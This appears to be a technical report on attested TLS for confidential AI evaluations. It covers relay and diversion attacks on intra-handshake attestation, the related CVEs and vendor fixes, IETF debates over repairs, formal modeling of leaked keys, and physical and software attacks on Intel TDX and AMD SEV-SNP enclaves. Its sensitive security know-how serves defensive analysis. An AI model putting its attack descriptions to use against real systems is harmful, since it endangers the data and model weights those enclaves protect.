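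The failures in rows 1 and 2 require no stolen key. Rows 4 and 6 fail because the model's attacker can obtain the session signing key. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) acknowledges that a binder with the server's public key relies on the private key staying secret.

This test seems fair, even though an ordinary TLS server also loses its protection when its signing key leaks. The researchers argue that if attested TLS fails in the same case, attestation adds little security and gives users a false sense of it. Their argument is persuasive because the session signing key is in the enclave's memory, while the platform guards the attestation key separately. Theft of the session signing key therefore need not expose the attestation key, and evidence tied to the connection's own secrets could still reveal the relay.

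None of the seven binders reaches level 3, because the application key depends on the server's Finished message and the evidence has to be sent before that message. The IETF working group's charter also rules out adding a later handshake message to carry the evidence. The researchers propose a different binder that, with a change to CertificateVerify, reaches level 2.

### Why two accounts disagree about level 1

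On 1 March 2026 the researchers wrote that all their binders failed even level 1, and Sardar quoted that text in a message of 24 April. In their drafts from September and November, they instead reported that the three binders containing the early exporter achieve level 1. They had also replaced one binder from the March list, the TLS nonce combined with the server's public key, with the attestation nonce combined with the early exporter.

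The later table better reflects the study's final results, because it summarizes the version that passed peer review. The order of the handshake messages is also a reason to expect level 1. To obtain evidence with the right early exporter, an attacker must forward the developer's ClientHello to the enclave unchanged, including gˣ. The enclave then encrypts the evidence under keys derived from gˣʸ. The attacker knows neither x nor y, so it cannot extract the evidence and use it in another connection.

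However, this reasoning assumes that the attacker can see the evidence only inside the TLS connection. On Intel TDX, the quote passes through the host before it reaches the enclave's TLS software. A hostile host could copy the quote and send it to the developer with its own key share. That would defeat level 1 for the binders in rows 3 and 5, and for row 7 if the host had stolen the session signing key. Whether level 1 holds in a model therefore probably depends on whether the model's attacker can read evidence on its way to the enclave, which might explain why the accounts differ.

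The disagreement has little practical effect on a confidential evaluation, because in both accounts no binder reaches level 3, the level that matters for W and T.

### What CVE-2026-33697 requires

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities, describes a relay attack that requires an extracted session signing key. Its severity is rated 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The attestation evidence in those versions covers the session signing key but not the TLS channel, so anyone with the key can relay or divert a connection.

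Sources differ on how hard it is to get that key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet allow for more routes, such as a bug in the enclave's code or another party that has the key because it supplied the key to the enclave at runtime. The November draft adds that attackers do not need physical access to the machine the client wants to reach.

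These accounts are compatible if the client accepts evidence from many machines. An attacker could run f in a genuine enclave on its own computer, extract the session signing key by physical means, and relay that enclave's evidence to the developer. A design that permits diversion therefore makes the relay attack easier. In a confidential evaluation, the host already has physical access to the chosen machine, so an evaluator whose host is also the developer should take the attack seriously.

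The Gemini pilot had the components of the binder in row 6, a nonce from each user and a public key in the attestation report. If its clients relied on these alone, an attacker with a stolen session signing key could also have carried out a relay attack on the pilot.

### Affected systems and vendor responses

Cocos AI is a platform that lets several parties compute on their combined data inside confidential virtual machines. The researchers reported the flaw to the platform's vendor, Ultraviolet, on 7 October 2025, and Ultraviolet acknowledged the report on 14 December. The researchers informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. The Cocos AI project publicly acknowledged the attacks on 27 February. Its post *TLS and TEEs* describes findings that also cover Contrast, the consortium's prototype and Meta's Private Processing.

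Edgeless Systems' Contrast runs groups of software containers in enclaves. Private Processing is Meta's enclave system for AI features in WhatsApp. Privasys maintains versions of common TLS libraries with attestation added. The attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, had adopted the prototype.

The next table lists the main relay and diversion advisories, with severity scores in brackets. It is based on the November draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, so the last column gives their assessment rather than the vendors'.

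| System | Advisories and CVEs in 2026 | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Advisory on 23 March (7.8); CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March (7.5); CVE-2026-119344 on 2 November (9.1) | Uses post-handshake attestation since version 0.9.0 |
| Consortium prototype | Declared vulnerable on 17 July; CVE-2026-112377 on 19 October (9.1) | Archived on 22 July |
| Contrast | Advisory on 29 July (7.4); CVE-2026-100835 on 27 September (9.1) | Optional workaround in version 1.16.0; still vulnerable, according to the researchers |
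| Privasys | Acknowledged on 9 and 10 July; five relay advisories on 3 September (9.1); diversion advisory on 6 September (7.4); six CVEs on 9 and 12 October (9.1) | Moved to post-handshake attestation on 4 September |
| Meta's Private Processing | CVE-2026-33697 (7.5), which the researchers apply to Meta and Contrast as well as Cocos AI | Still vulnerable, according to the researchers |

The TLS-a draft was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. A successor draft is still disputed at the IETF, and the researchers say it is also vulnerable.

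Contrast's workaround relies on a list of hardware identifiers. The researchers object that users must trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right ones, which makes the company part of the trusted computing base. Meta's case is harder to judge from outside because the researchers base their assessment on its published specification. They report that the updated specification follows the withdrawn draft.

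The severity scores are a rough guide at best. The five Privasys relay advisories had a score of 7.4 in the September draft by Sardar and colleagues, and 9.1 by November. The number of advisories also exaggerates the protocol flaw, because many of the 39 vendor advisories and 20 CVEs counted in the November draft concern coding errors in areas such as key storage and parsing.

The core finding is better supported than the scores. Several vendors accepted it, and participants in IETF discussions reproduced it. Some inserted a different binder into the researchers' ProVerif model, and others built their own models and a working demonstration of the attack. The published advisories do not depend on the weak hash functions or weak Diffie-Hellman groups that the model also allows. The researchers have not released exploit code and say they took no real data from any real system.

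### What formal analysis found and missed

Before the relay study, the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's Private Processing. Sardar calls the review thorough but reports that it missed the relay attack and used no formal methods. This is good evidence that a careful manual review can miss such a flaw, but weaker evidence about how manual review and formal methods compare in general, because it is a single case and the reviewers had to examine a whole system.

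Formal analysis can miss the flaw too. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues note that an earlier study, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, could not find the vulnerability behind CVE-2026-33697, although it also used ProVerif. The earlier study checked which server the client had reached, while the later one checked whether the client and the enclave associated the same evidence with the same key.

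Sardar once favored intra-handshake attestation, which he now opposes. In a 2024 conference proposal, he described it as a way to combine high security, supported by formal verification, with low latency. In April 2026, he wrote that the analysis had shown the opposite of what the design was meant to achieve.

### One construction or the whole trust mechanism

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the research but argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. It rejects press coverage from July 2026 that said the "core trust mechanism" of confidential computing was broken and might not be fixable.

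The attack traces support Anjuna on this point. In each one, the chip signs what it should, but the client draws the wrong conclusion from the signature. Cocos AI and Privasys also kept using enclaves and responded by changing when they attest. But independent teams made the same mistake in at least five systems, and the IETF draft meant to standardize the approach contained it too.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues go further and call early attestation one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its flaws have higher severity scores than published attacks on the hardware. They compare scores of up to 9.6 for these flaws with 5.3 for BadRAM, an attack on AMD's memory protection. This comparison is not convincing. Two physical attacks on the list, TEE.fail and wiretap.fail, have no score because Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks. An attacker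 who used either attack to extract a session signing key would have what the relay attack in CVE-2026-33697 requires.

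## Choosing a repair that ties the evidence to the connection

Cocos AI and Privasys responded to the relay attacks by moving attestation to after the handshake. Designers could instead repair attestation within the handshake, so that applications need not wait for evidence on a connection that already looks ready. The choice depends on which connection values exist when the chip signs the evidence and which keys an attacker might steal.

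### Five repairs inside the handshake

RA-TLS and TLS-a lost server authentication because the evidence replaced the usual certificate. To restore it, the server must prove that it holds both the long-term key that a certificate authority has certified and the session signing key that the evidence covers. Sardar and colleagues analyzed five repairs. Three change how the server signs the handshake, by altering the CertificateVerify message, sending two CertificateVerify messages or using a new signature algorithm. The fourth sends the evidence in a new handshake message. The fifth ties the evidence to the value of a new exporter, which TLS can compute during the handshake.

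| Repair | Authenticates the server | Binds evidence to the shared secret and handshake key | Binds evidence to the application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CertificateVerify | Yes | No | No |
| Two CertificateVerify messages | Yes | No | No |
| New signature algorithm | Yes | No | No |
| New attestation message | Yes | No | No |
| New exporter | Yes | Yes | No |

Server authentication stops an outsider from diverting the developer to another machine. It gives an evaluator less protection against the host, because the host may control the certified key. A host that controls this key could authenticate as itself and relay evidence from an enclave elsewhere, if it also had that enclave's session signing key.

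The TLS key schedule explains the last two columns. Slightly simplified, it runs:

> handshake secret = extract(gˣʸ)
>
> handshake key = derive(handshake secret, transcript up to ServerHello)
>
> main secret = extract(handshake secret)
>
> application key = derive(main secret, transcript up to the server's Finished)

The chip signs the evidence after ServerHello, when both ends can already compute gˣʸ. A new exporter can therefore derive a value from the handshake secret, so that the evidence matches only one shared secret and one handshake key. The evidence still can't be tied to the application key, because that key depends on a transcript that includes the evidence, and the evidence would have to contain a value computed from itself.

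The new exporter probably comes closer to covering the application key than it appears to in the table, because no further secret enters the schedule after gˣʸ. An attacker who does not know gˣʸ cannot alter the encrypted messages between ServerHello and Finished, so two ends that agree on the handshake key should also agree on the application key. The two ends could disagree if the attacker can compute gˣʸ, for instance because they accepted a weak Diffie-Hellman group, but then the attacker can read W anyway.

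The IETF's working group on attested TLS, SEAT, cannot simply adopt the new exporter. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, allows new TLS extensions and the use of existing exporters, but forbids adding, removing or modifying handshake messages, changing the key schedule, or creating new TLS authentication mechanisms. Four of the five repairs seem to break the rules on messages or the key schedule, and a new signature algorithm may count as a new authentication mechanism. Sardar therefore argues that intra-handshake attestation can be made secure only with changes that the charter forbids.

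### Attestation with exported authenticators

The main post-handshake proposal uses exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature that lets one end of an open connection prove a further identity. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, add evidence to it. In their protocol:

1. The client and the enclave complete an ordinary TLS handshake, which the enclave signs with its session signing key. The public half is pk.
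2. The client sends an authenticator request with a fresh nonce n.
3. The enclave computes three exporter values, E₁, E₂ and E₃, using n as the context and a different label for each.
4. The enclave obtains evidence that covers pk and E₁:

> evidence = sign(attestation key, hash(pk ‖ E₁) ‖ state)

5. It sends a Certificate message with the certificate for its long-term key, and the evidence in an extension.
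6. It sends a CertificateVerify message, in which the long-term key signs a hash of E₂, the client's request and the new Certificate message.
7. It sends a Finished message, a checksum under the key E₃ that also covers the CertificateVerify message.
8. The client computes the same exporter values and checks all three messages and the evidence. Only then does it send W.

TLS derives the exporter secret from the same inputs as the application key, so a client and an enclave that compute the same E₁ also have the same application key. In a relay attack, the enclave's evidence contains the exporter value of its connection with the attacker, which differs from the value the developer expects. A stolen session signing key does not make the two values equal.

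This argument is strong, but it does not yet prove the whole protocol secure. Jonathan Hoyland analyzed exported authenticators without attestation in a 2018 thesis, and in March 2026 Sardar and colleagues were still analyzing the combination with ProVerif. Their intended attacker model, described in an earlier presentation of *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Fossati, Sardar and colleagues, 2025), includes leaks of the long-term key or the attestation key but excludes changes to the enclave between the check and its use.

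Developers have also begun to test the design. A prototype ran at a hackathon but supported only Intel TDX, according to the minutes of the group's November 2025 meeting (IETF, *SEAT*, 2025). Its developers thought the binding's specification had a bug, because the draft did not clearly define which exported value belonged in the evidence. The March 2026 version gives explicit formulas for that value.

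Hoyland's analysis also showed that exported authenticators do not bind to each other, he told the group in March 2026, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. If a server attests twice on one connection, each authenticator is tied to the connection, but the client has no guarantee that both came from the same device. This matters for an evaluator, who might request evidence on connecting and again once the enclave has loaded W, and would need to know that both describe the same enclave. Sardar replied that runtime measurements should provide this guarantee, though his model treats them as constants. It may be simpler for f to choose a random identifier at startup and have the chip sign it in both pieces of evidence.

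### Stopping data from leaving too early

After an ordinary handshake, the connection is ready for use, and an application could send W before the evidence arrives. Paul Wouters raised this problem at the November 2025 meeting, and doubted that formal analysis would cover it. A protocol model can contain the rule easily enough:

> SendW(W)@i ⇒ EvidenceAccepted(c)@j, with j < i

Here c is the connection that carries W. The analyst writes the client in the model to wait, so the proof succeeds whether or not the real client waits. The real client's code must therefore ensure that it does.

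Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of the group's chairs, has suggested a gating layer between TLS and the application that blocks all data until attestation succeeds. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator can each use a small upload program that can open connections only through this layer, and an engineer could review such a program in full. Retrofitting a large web application would be harder, since many parts of it may be able to write to the connection.

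### The dispute over a public binder

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intra-handshake successor to TLS-a, known as early attestation. Four of its five authors also work on the exported-authenticator draft, so they don't oppose post-handshake attestation. They want a version that works entirely within TLS, so that security does not depend on application code and each end knows the other's state as soon as the handshake completes. Such a version would avoid Wouters's problem.

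The ordinary exporter does not exist when their enclave produces evidence. They use the public transcript instead:

> base = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello), length)
>
> binder = HKDF-Expand-Label(base, "attestation", Hash(pk), length)

The zero takes the place of the usual secret key, so anyone who knows the two messages and pk can compute the binder. Sheffer and colleagues argue that the binder need not be secret. Both ends contribute fresh random values and key shares to the transcript, which makes each binder unique to one connection. An eavesdropper can copy the messages but lacks the secret exponents needed to complete a handshake with them. They conclude that the binder resists relay as well as an exporter does. They also assume that the enclave generates the session signing key and never releases it.

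Sardar and colleagues, who assume an attacker can obtain the session signing key, reply that the binder cannot prevent relay attacks because it contains no shared secret. But their published ProVerif results do not establish this, because none of the seven binders they tested covers the ServerHello, which contains the server's key share.

Hoyland's criterion requires proof that the TLS endpoint shares cryptographic state with the attester. A public binder shows that the attester had information about the connection, but not that it has the connection's keys. As long as the session signing key stays secret, the CertificateVerify signature links the TLS endpoint to the attester. If the key leaks, the client must also assume that a genuine enclave produces evidence only for handshakes it carried out itself.

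That assumption holds if the TLS software runs inside the enclave and the client checks its measurement. Suppose an attacker has stolen the session signing key and answers the developer with a key share gᵇ. The attacker needs evidence for a ServerHello containing gᵇ, but the enclave produces evidence only for a ServerHello that it wrote, with its own share gʸ. If the attacker forwards the enclave's ServerHello instead, the developer derives gˣʸ, which the attacker cannot compute, so the relay seems to fail either way.

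The result is different if the TLS software runs outside the enclave, which Sheffer and colleagues also permit. A malicious host can carry out the handshake with gᵇ and pass the transcript hash to the enclave. The enclave checks that pk is its own and returns evidence. The host signs CertificateVerify with the stolen key, and the developer accepts. An exporter would not help if the enclave accepted the exported value from the same host, because the host knows the secrets of its own connection.

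The critics are therefore right that early attestation depends on the key in this split arrangement. Their objection looks too broad when the TLS software runs inside a measured enclave, though this reasoning is no substitute for a machine-checked proof. Sheffer and colleagues write that their design still needs formal validation.

The two sides also disagree about how likely the leak is. Ionuț Mihalcea, a co-author of both drafts, asked in March 2026 why the analysis considered only a leak of the session signing key, when a different key might leak instead. Sardar answered that this was the case in which the attack worked, and that a key could also leak briefly or through the protocol that supplies it to the enclave. The assumption can fail even if the key does not leak. Sardar and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which some random-number instructions returned insufficiently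 random values while reporting success. If such values reached the enclave's key generator, an attacker might be able to guess the key.

### Where the working group stands

The charter does not forbid intra-handshake attestation as such. Wouters, speaking as an area director, said in November 2025 that the group had so far excluded nothing. The first version of early attestation added a new handshake message, and the chairs' slides for March 2026 listed the IETF group's initial proposal as out of scope. The third revision moved the evidence into an extension of the Certificate message and separated the binder from the key schedule. Sardar objected at the March meeting that this revision still modified the schedule. The August revision uses the separate computation given above, and Sheffer and colleagues maintain that it does not modify the schedule.

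*SEAT Architecture*, a July 2026 presentation by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, describes both approaches as reading the key schedule without changing it. Early attestation copies the transcript hash after ServerHello, and post-handshake attestation takes an exported value after the handshake. On that view, both designs comply with the charter, so the group has to choose between them on other grounds.

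The supporters of each draft have asked the group to adopt it. The chairs decided that the group should first agree on use cases and then judge the proposals against them. In a March 2026 poll on early attestation, 7 participants had read the latest revision and 19 had not. By 20 September, the group had adopted only the use-cases document, according to the IETF list of drafts. Both protocol drafts had new revisions that week but remained individual proposals.

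Giri Mandyam has suggested combining both methods, but Sardar and colleagues object that this adds complexity without an evident security benefit over post-handshake attestation alone. Whichever approach the group adopts, an evaluation needs a way to attest again after the enclave has loaded W. TLS has no standard message for a server to authenticate itself again after the handshake. Sheffer and colleagues list several options, including a new connection for each fresh piece of evidence and a proposed message called CertificateUpdate. Exported authenticators already work on an open connection.

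### Protecting the key, or sending the secret later

Another approach is to make the session signing key harder to steal. AMD SEV-SNP can divide an enclave into four privilege levels. A small program in the most privileged level could hold the key and sign handshakes for the operating system and the TLS server below it. A bug in the TLS server would not expose the key directly, but an attacker who controlled that server could still request signatures from the program, unless the program also checked the handshake. The division also would not stop a physical attack that reads the enclave's whole memory.

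*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which attests the server's current key share, gʸ, instead of its signing key. The attestation shows that the share originated in the protected environment, while ordinary TLS separately authenticates the service. Attesting gʸ makes sense because a thief with only the signing key still cannot compute the shared secret, gˣʸ. Applications and TLS libraries need no changes.

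Attesting before provisioning secrets relies less on the TLS handshake. Anjuna presents this order, "attest-then-provision", as an alternative to the flawed construction. In the running example, the enclave would generate an encryption key pair and include a hash of the public key in its evidence. The developer would check the evidence and encrypt W under that public key before uploading it. A relay attacker would receive only ciphertext, even if it controlled the TLS connection.

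This is essentially the repaired toy protocol, and its security depends on the enclave's decryption key. Anyone who later stole that key could decrypt a recorded upload, so the enclave should use a new key for each run and delete it afterward. The developer should still send the ciphertext over TLS, which adds protection from outsiders and hides which files it is sending.

### Post-quantum key exchange

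A large quantum computer could recover gˣʸ from recorded key shares, so TLS is moving to key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs) designed to resist such attacks. In a KEM, the client sends a public key, and the server returns a ciphertext from which only the client can recover the shared secret. This secret enters the TLS key schedule in the same place as gˣʸ, so the limits on what evidence can contain during the handshake stay the same.

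The existing ProVerif results do not automatically apply to key encapsulation, because Sardar and colleagues modeled only Diffie-Hellman over finite fields or elliptic curves. An analyst has to replace the equation (gˣ)ʸ = (gʸ)ˣ with rules for encapsulation and decapsulation and rerun the proofs.

A proof that the two ends agree on the shared secret may also fail to show that they are on the same connection. In a simple KEM, the server chooses a secret K and encrypts it under the client's public key. A relay attacker could connect to the enclave, learn K, and encrypt the same K for the developer. Both connections would then have the same shared secret, so evidence bound only to K would pass. ML-KEM, the standardized KEM, blocks this simple version of the attack by mixing a hash of the public key into the secret. TLS exporters also depend on the transcript, which differs between the two connections.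 A model that treats the KEM as an ideal version of Diffie-Hellman would not capture this attack.

Post-quantum key exchange also does not change how the chip signs evidence. If the chip uses a signature algorithm that a quantum computer can break, a future attacker could forge evidence. This threatens evaluations held after such a computer exists, whereas uploads of W are already at risk without post-quantum key exchange, because an attacker can record them today and decrypt them later.

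### Choosing a channel for the evaluation

| What the attacker may be able to do | Suitable channel |
|---|---|
| Control the network, but not steal the session signing key | Early attestation with the transcript binder, or exported authenticators; an ordinary certificate in both cases |
| Steal the session signing key | Exported authenticators, with the TLS software inside the measured enclave |
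| Run or compromise another machine that the client would accept | The same, plus an agreed list of permitted machines |
| Steal the attestation key | No binder is enough; the client also needs a credential that the attacker cannot obtain |
| Record traffic and decrypt it years later | Exported authenticators over a connection with post-quantum key exchange |

An evaluator whose host is also the developer should plan for a stolen session signing key, which makes exported authenticators the better choice even though their full proof is unfinished. The evaluator's upload program should refuse to send T until it has accepted evidence that was produced after the enclave loaded W and that includes the commitment com(W, k) in what the chip signs. The developer has to send W before that evidence exists, so its program can check only that the enclave is running f. If the weights are worth tens of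 millions of dollars, encrypting W under an attested key as well is reasonable, so that a mistake in the TLS layer alone does not expose them.

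## Adding leaked keys and compromised enclaves to the model

The right channel for an evaluation depends on which keys an attacker might steal, but a formal analysis covers a theft only if the model has a rule for it. In the repaired toy protocol, no rule lets the attestation key leave the platform, so the proof applies only to platforms whose key never leaks. Analysts remove this assumption by adding thefts to the model and rewriting each goal to specify which thefts may break it.

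### Reveal rules and conditional goals

A reveal rule gives a key to the attacker and records an event. In Tamarin, the rule and the new secrecy goal for the toy protocol look like this:

```
rule Reveal_attestation_key:
  [ !AttKey(~ak) ]
  --[ RevealAK(pk(~ak)) ]->
  [ Out(~ak) ]

lemma secrecy_of_W_unless_revealed:
  "All W m #i. SendW(W, m) @ #i ==>
     (not (Ex #j. K(W) @ #j))
     | (Ex #k. RevealAK(m) @ #k & #k < #i)"
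```

SendW now also records m, the public attestation key that the client used to check the evidence. Under the lemma, W must stay secret unless the attacker obtained the matching private key before the client sent W, so a later leak must not expose W. The repaired protocol still satisfies the lemma because an attestation key cannot decrypt anything.

The ProVerif version adds a small process:

```
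event RevealAK(vkey).
query v: vkey; attacker(W) ==> event(RevealAK(v)).

let LeakAK(ak: skey) =
  event RevealAK(vk(ak));
  out(c, ak).
```

The main process then runs `LeakAK(ak)` in parallel with the client and the enclave. As with Running in an agreement proof, the event in `LeakAK` must come before the output, or ProVerif would report an attack that the exception should cover. The exception also covers a leak that happens after the upload but before the attacker learns W. ProVerif can divide a run into stages called phases, so the analyst can test late leaks separately by moving `LeakAK` to a later phase.

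Exceptions that are too generous hide attacks. Sardar allows the integrity and freshness of evidence to fail after a leak of the attestation key, and server authentication to fail after a leak of either that key or the session signing key. He allows no exception for the correlation goals, so a relay with a stolen session signing key counts as an attack in his analysis. Allowing those goals to fail after a leak of the session signing key would have hidden the flaw behind CVE-2026-33697.

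A goal proved to hold "unless A or B leaks" may still hold when A or B does leak. To check, the analyst removes one exception at a time and reruns the tool.

### Five compromises, ranked by reach

| Compromise | What the attacker gains | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Session signing key | Can sign TLS handshakes as the enclave | One enclave |
| Enclave memory | The session signing key, W and T | One enclave |
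| Forged evidence | Valid evidence for any measurement | One machine, while the attacker controls it |
| Attestation key | The same, without needing the machine | One machine's identity |
| Manufacturer-level key | Can certify attestation keys of its own making | Every machine of that make |

The order only partly reflects severity. An attacker who can read an enclave's memory can also take its session signing key, and an attacker with a manufacturer-level key can do anything that one attestation key allows. But no number of attestation keys would let an attacker read W from a genuine enclave that already holds it, and an attacker who can read that enclave may be unable to forge any evidence.

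Some real keys fall between these levels. A leak of AMD's provider-specific VLEK affects every machine where the provider uses it. On Intel TDX, the quoting enclave holds the attestation key in its memory, so an attack that reads enclave memory might also expose that key.

Two of the compromises need rules that do more than reveal a stored key. For the repaired toy protocol, these could be:

```
rule Read_enclave:
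  [ Enclave_1(~sk) ]
  --[ ReadMemory(pk(~sk)) ]->
  [ Enclave_1(~sk), Out(~sk) ]

rule Forge_evidence:
  [ !AttKey(~ak), In(<meas, n, x>) ]
  --[ Forge(pk(~ak)) ]->
  [ Out(sign(<meas, n, x>, ~ak)) ]
```

`Read_enclave` puts the fact `Enclave_1` back after using it, so the enclave keeps running. A similar rule for a later step would output W. In `Forge_evidence`, the attacker chooses the measurement, nonce and binder, and the machine signs them, but the attacker never learns the attestation key.

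Jacomme, Kremer and Scerri (2017), in *Symbolic Models for Isolated Execution Environments*, model an attacker who owns genuine enclave hardware. They write report(m, P) for evidence that program P produced message m, and leave out the keys behind it. Anyone who knows P can check a report and recover the message:

> check(report(m, P), P) = m

The owner of such hardware can write a program that requests reports on any message. Jacomme and colleagues therefore let the attacker create report(m, P) directly for any program P not on a trusted list. They call a function with such a condition a guarded function. Tamarin doesn't support these, so they declare *report* private, add a rule that applies it on the attacker's behalf, and discard runs in which the rule is applied to a trusted P. They proved five protocols secure this way, some with helper lemmas. One of the protocols is outsourced computation,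 in which a remote enclave works on a client's secret data.

In the running example, the trusted list would contain only f. The model would then assume that no machine can produce false evidence for f, which recent attacks contradict. The guards compare terms and do not refer to earlier events, so it is easier to represent a machine that becomes compromised during a run with an explicit rule such as `Forge_evidence`.

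### What recent attacks justify

Two physical attacks from October 2025 justify the rules for stolen keys. According to Keysight (2025), WireTap let an attacker with about $1,000 of equipment produce evidence that looked like a genuine enclave's. It worked on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail also worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. An enclave may well use OpenSSL for its session signing key. There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. According to SecurityWeek, it affects Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and also breaks Nvidia GPU attestation, which relies on a confidential virtual machine.

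DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, lets an attacker change protected data as well as read it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory-bus device built from parts that cost $159. An attacker needs brief physical access to install the device and can do everything else in software. On TDX, the researchers launched their own virtual machine and obtained valid evidence with another program's measurement. In the running example, a host could run a program that copies T to disk and present it to the evaluator as f. This forgery works even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode.

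In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch a victim's enclave into debug mode, copy its memory, and restore its original settings. Each attempt to set the debug flag had a 50% chance of success. The victim's evidence looked the same afterward, so a second attestation would not reveal the theft. This attack justifies separate rules for reading memory and forging evidence, because TDX's stronger mode stops only the memory reading.

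*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that achieves similar results on AMD. It can read and change an enclave's memory or forge valid evidence. The attacker must control the server's BIOS and the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack also requires an attached device such as a graphics card, which a server for AI evaluations normally has. Reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested only one chip, the EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

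The SKYFALL attack leaks part of an enclave's state to the hypervisor through a flaw the paper lists as CVE-2026-40671. The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key. They made the test easier by changing the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could reach that moment by stepping through the program. The attack supports a rule that reveals a key better than one that reveals all of the model weights W, which are far larger than a processor's registers.

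| Attack | Made public | Hardware | Access | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | October 2025 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Physical | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical | Signing keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access, then software | Enclave memory and forged evidence, both shown on TDX |
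| Mior | November 2026 | AMD EPYC, Zen 5 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Enclave memory and forged evidence |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | Part of the enclave's state |

None of these attacks obtained a manufacturer-level key. The rule for that key covers other failures, such as theft from the manufacturer or a mistake in certification.

### Physical access and the host

Manufacturers treat software and physical attacks differently. AMD's design is meant to withstand a malicious hypervisor and BIOS, so Mior and SKYFALL are failures by AMD's own standard. The company lists fixes for both, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers the platform firmware for SKYFALL in November and for Mior in December.

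Intel (2025) still considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to The Hacker News (2025), Arm took the same position when researchers reported Battering RAM, another physical attack. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a fix that the company chose to issue for a physical attack outside its threat model.

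Excluding physical attacks is a poor fit for an evaluation on a rival's machine, though it may be reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company with guarded buildings and little interest in the bank's data. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as routes to physical access, but a rival that hosts the machine already has that access. The model should therefore allow the host to read enclave memory and forge evidence.

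With both rules active, no change to the channel can keep the other party's secret from the host. The parties need a different host or physical safeguards that they both trust.

### One leaked key can speak for any machine

A client normally accepts any attestation key that the manufacturer has certified. An attacker who steals the key of one old server in a distant data center can therefore sign evidence containing the measurement of f, the developer's nonce and a binder for the attacker's own connection. The certificate chain leads to the right manufacturer, so the client accepts evidence for an enclave that does not exist.

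The Tamarin lemma above would still hold, because m is whichever key the client accepted, and the attacker had stolen that key. To require more, the analyst names the agreed machine, a, in the contract and changes the exception:

| Exception | W depends on |
|---|---|
| The attacker had the key that the client accepted | Every machine the client would accept |
| The attacker had the key of machine a | Machine a |

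The protocol satisfies the stricter version only if the client pins the machine's identity, so that it accepts evidence only from one specific machine. On SEV-SNP, the client should pin the chip's identifier instead of its attestation key, because the key changes with the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that verifiers use this identifier and the firmware version numbers to fetch the right certificate from AMD. The client should check that the certificate belongs to the pinned chip, since an attacker with a stolen key can write any identifier in the report.

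Evidence signed with a provider's VLEK is less suitable for pinning because many machines can share the key. Shen and Qin also note that AMD uses the chip's own key to protect the VLEK on its way to the machine. An attacker who stole a chip's key might therefore obtain the provider's VLEK.

Pinning protects the parties from leaks on other people's machines. It does not help if the host has stolen the key of machine a.

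### What revocation and updates restore

If a manufacturer learns that an attestation key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. Clients that check the revocation list then reject evidence signed with that key. In the model, the exception narrows to leaked keys that are not yet on the client's copy of the list. Revocation still depends on the manufacturer detecting the leak, and a host that has stolen its own machine's key has a strong incentive to hide the theft.

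A firmware update can make a stolen key useless even if nobody noticed the theft. AMD derives each version's key from a secret root seed on the chip. Slightly simplified:

> seed for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Since the hash is one-way, an attacker who steals the seed for version 20 can compute the seed for version 19 but not the one for version 21. A client that requires version 21 or later is therefore safe from the stolen seed. The client has to set this minimum itself, because otherwise the attacker can keep presenting the old version.

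Shen and Qin broke this protection on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, by extracting the root seed with a software-only attack. They tested the attack on EPYC 7413 chips. An attacker with the root seed can compute the key for any version, including future ones, so requiring a minimum version doesn't protect the client. The only remedy is to stop accepting any chip whose root seed has been stolen.

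When an update fixes a flaw, clients can often check that the machine has the update. AMD's May security bulletin (2026) has a column of attestation version values. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a Milan flaw, CVE-2025-54510, with a minimum SNP version of 0x1D (29) and a mitigation bit.

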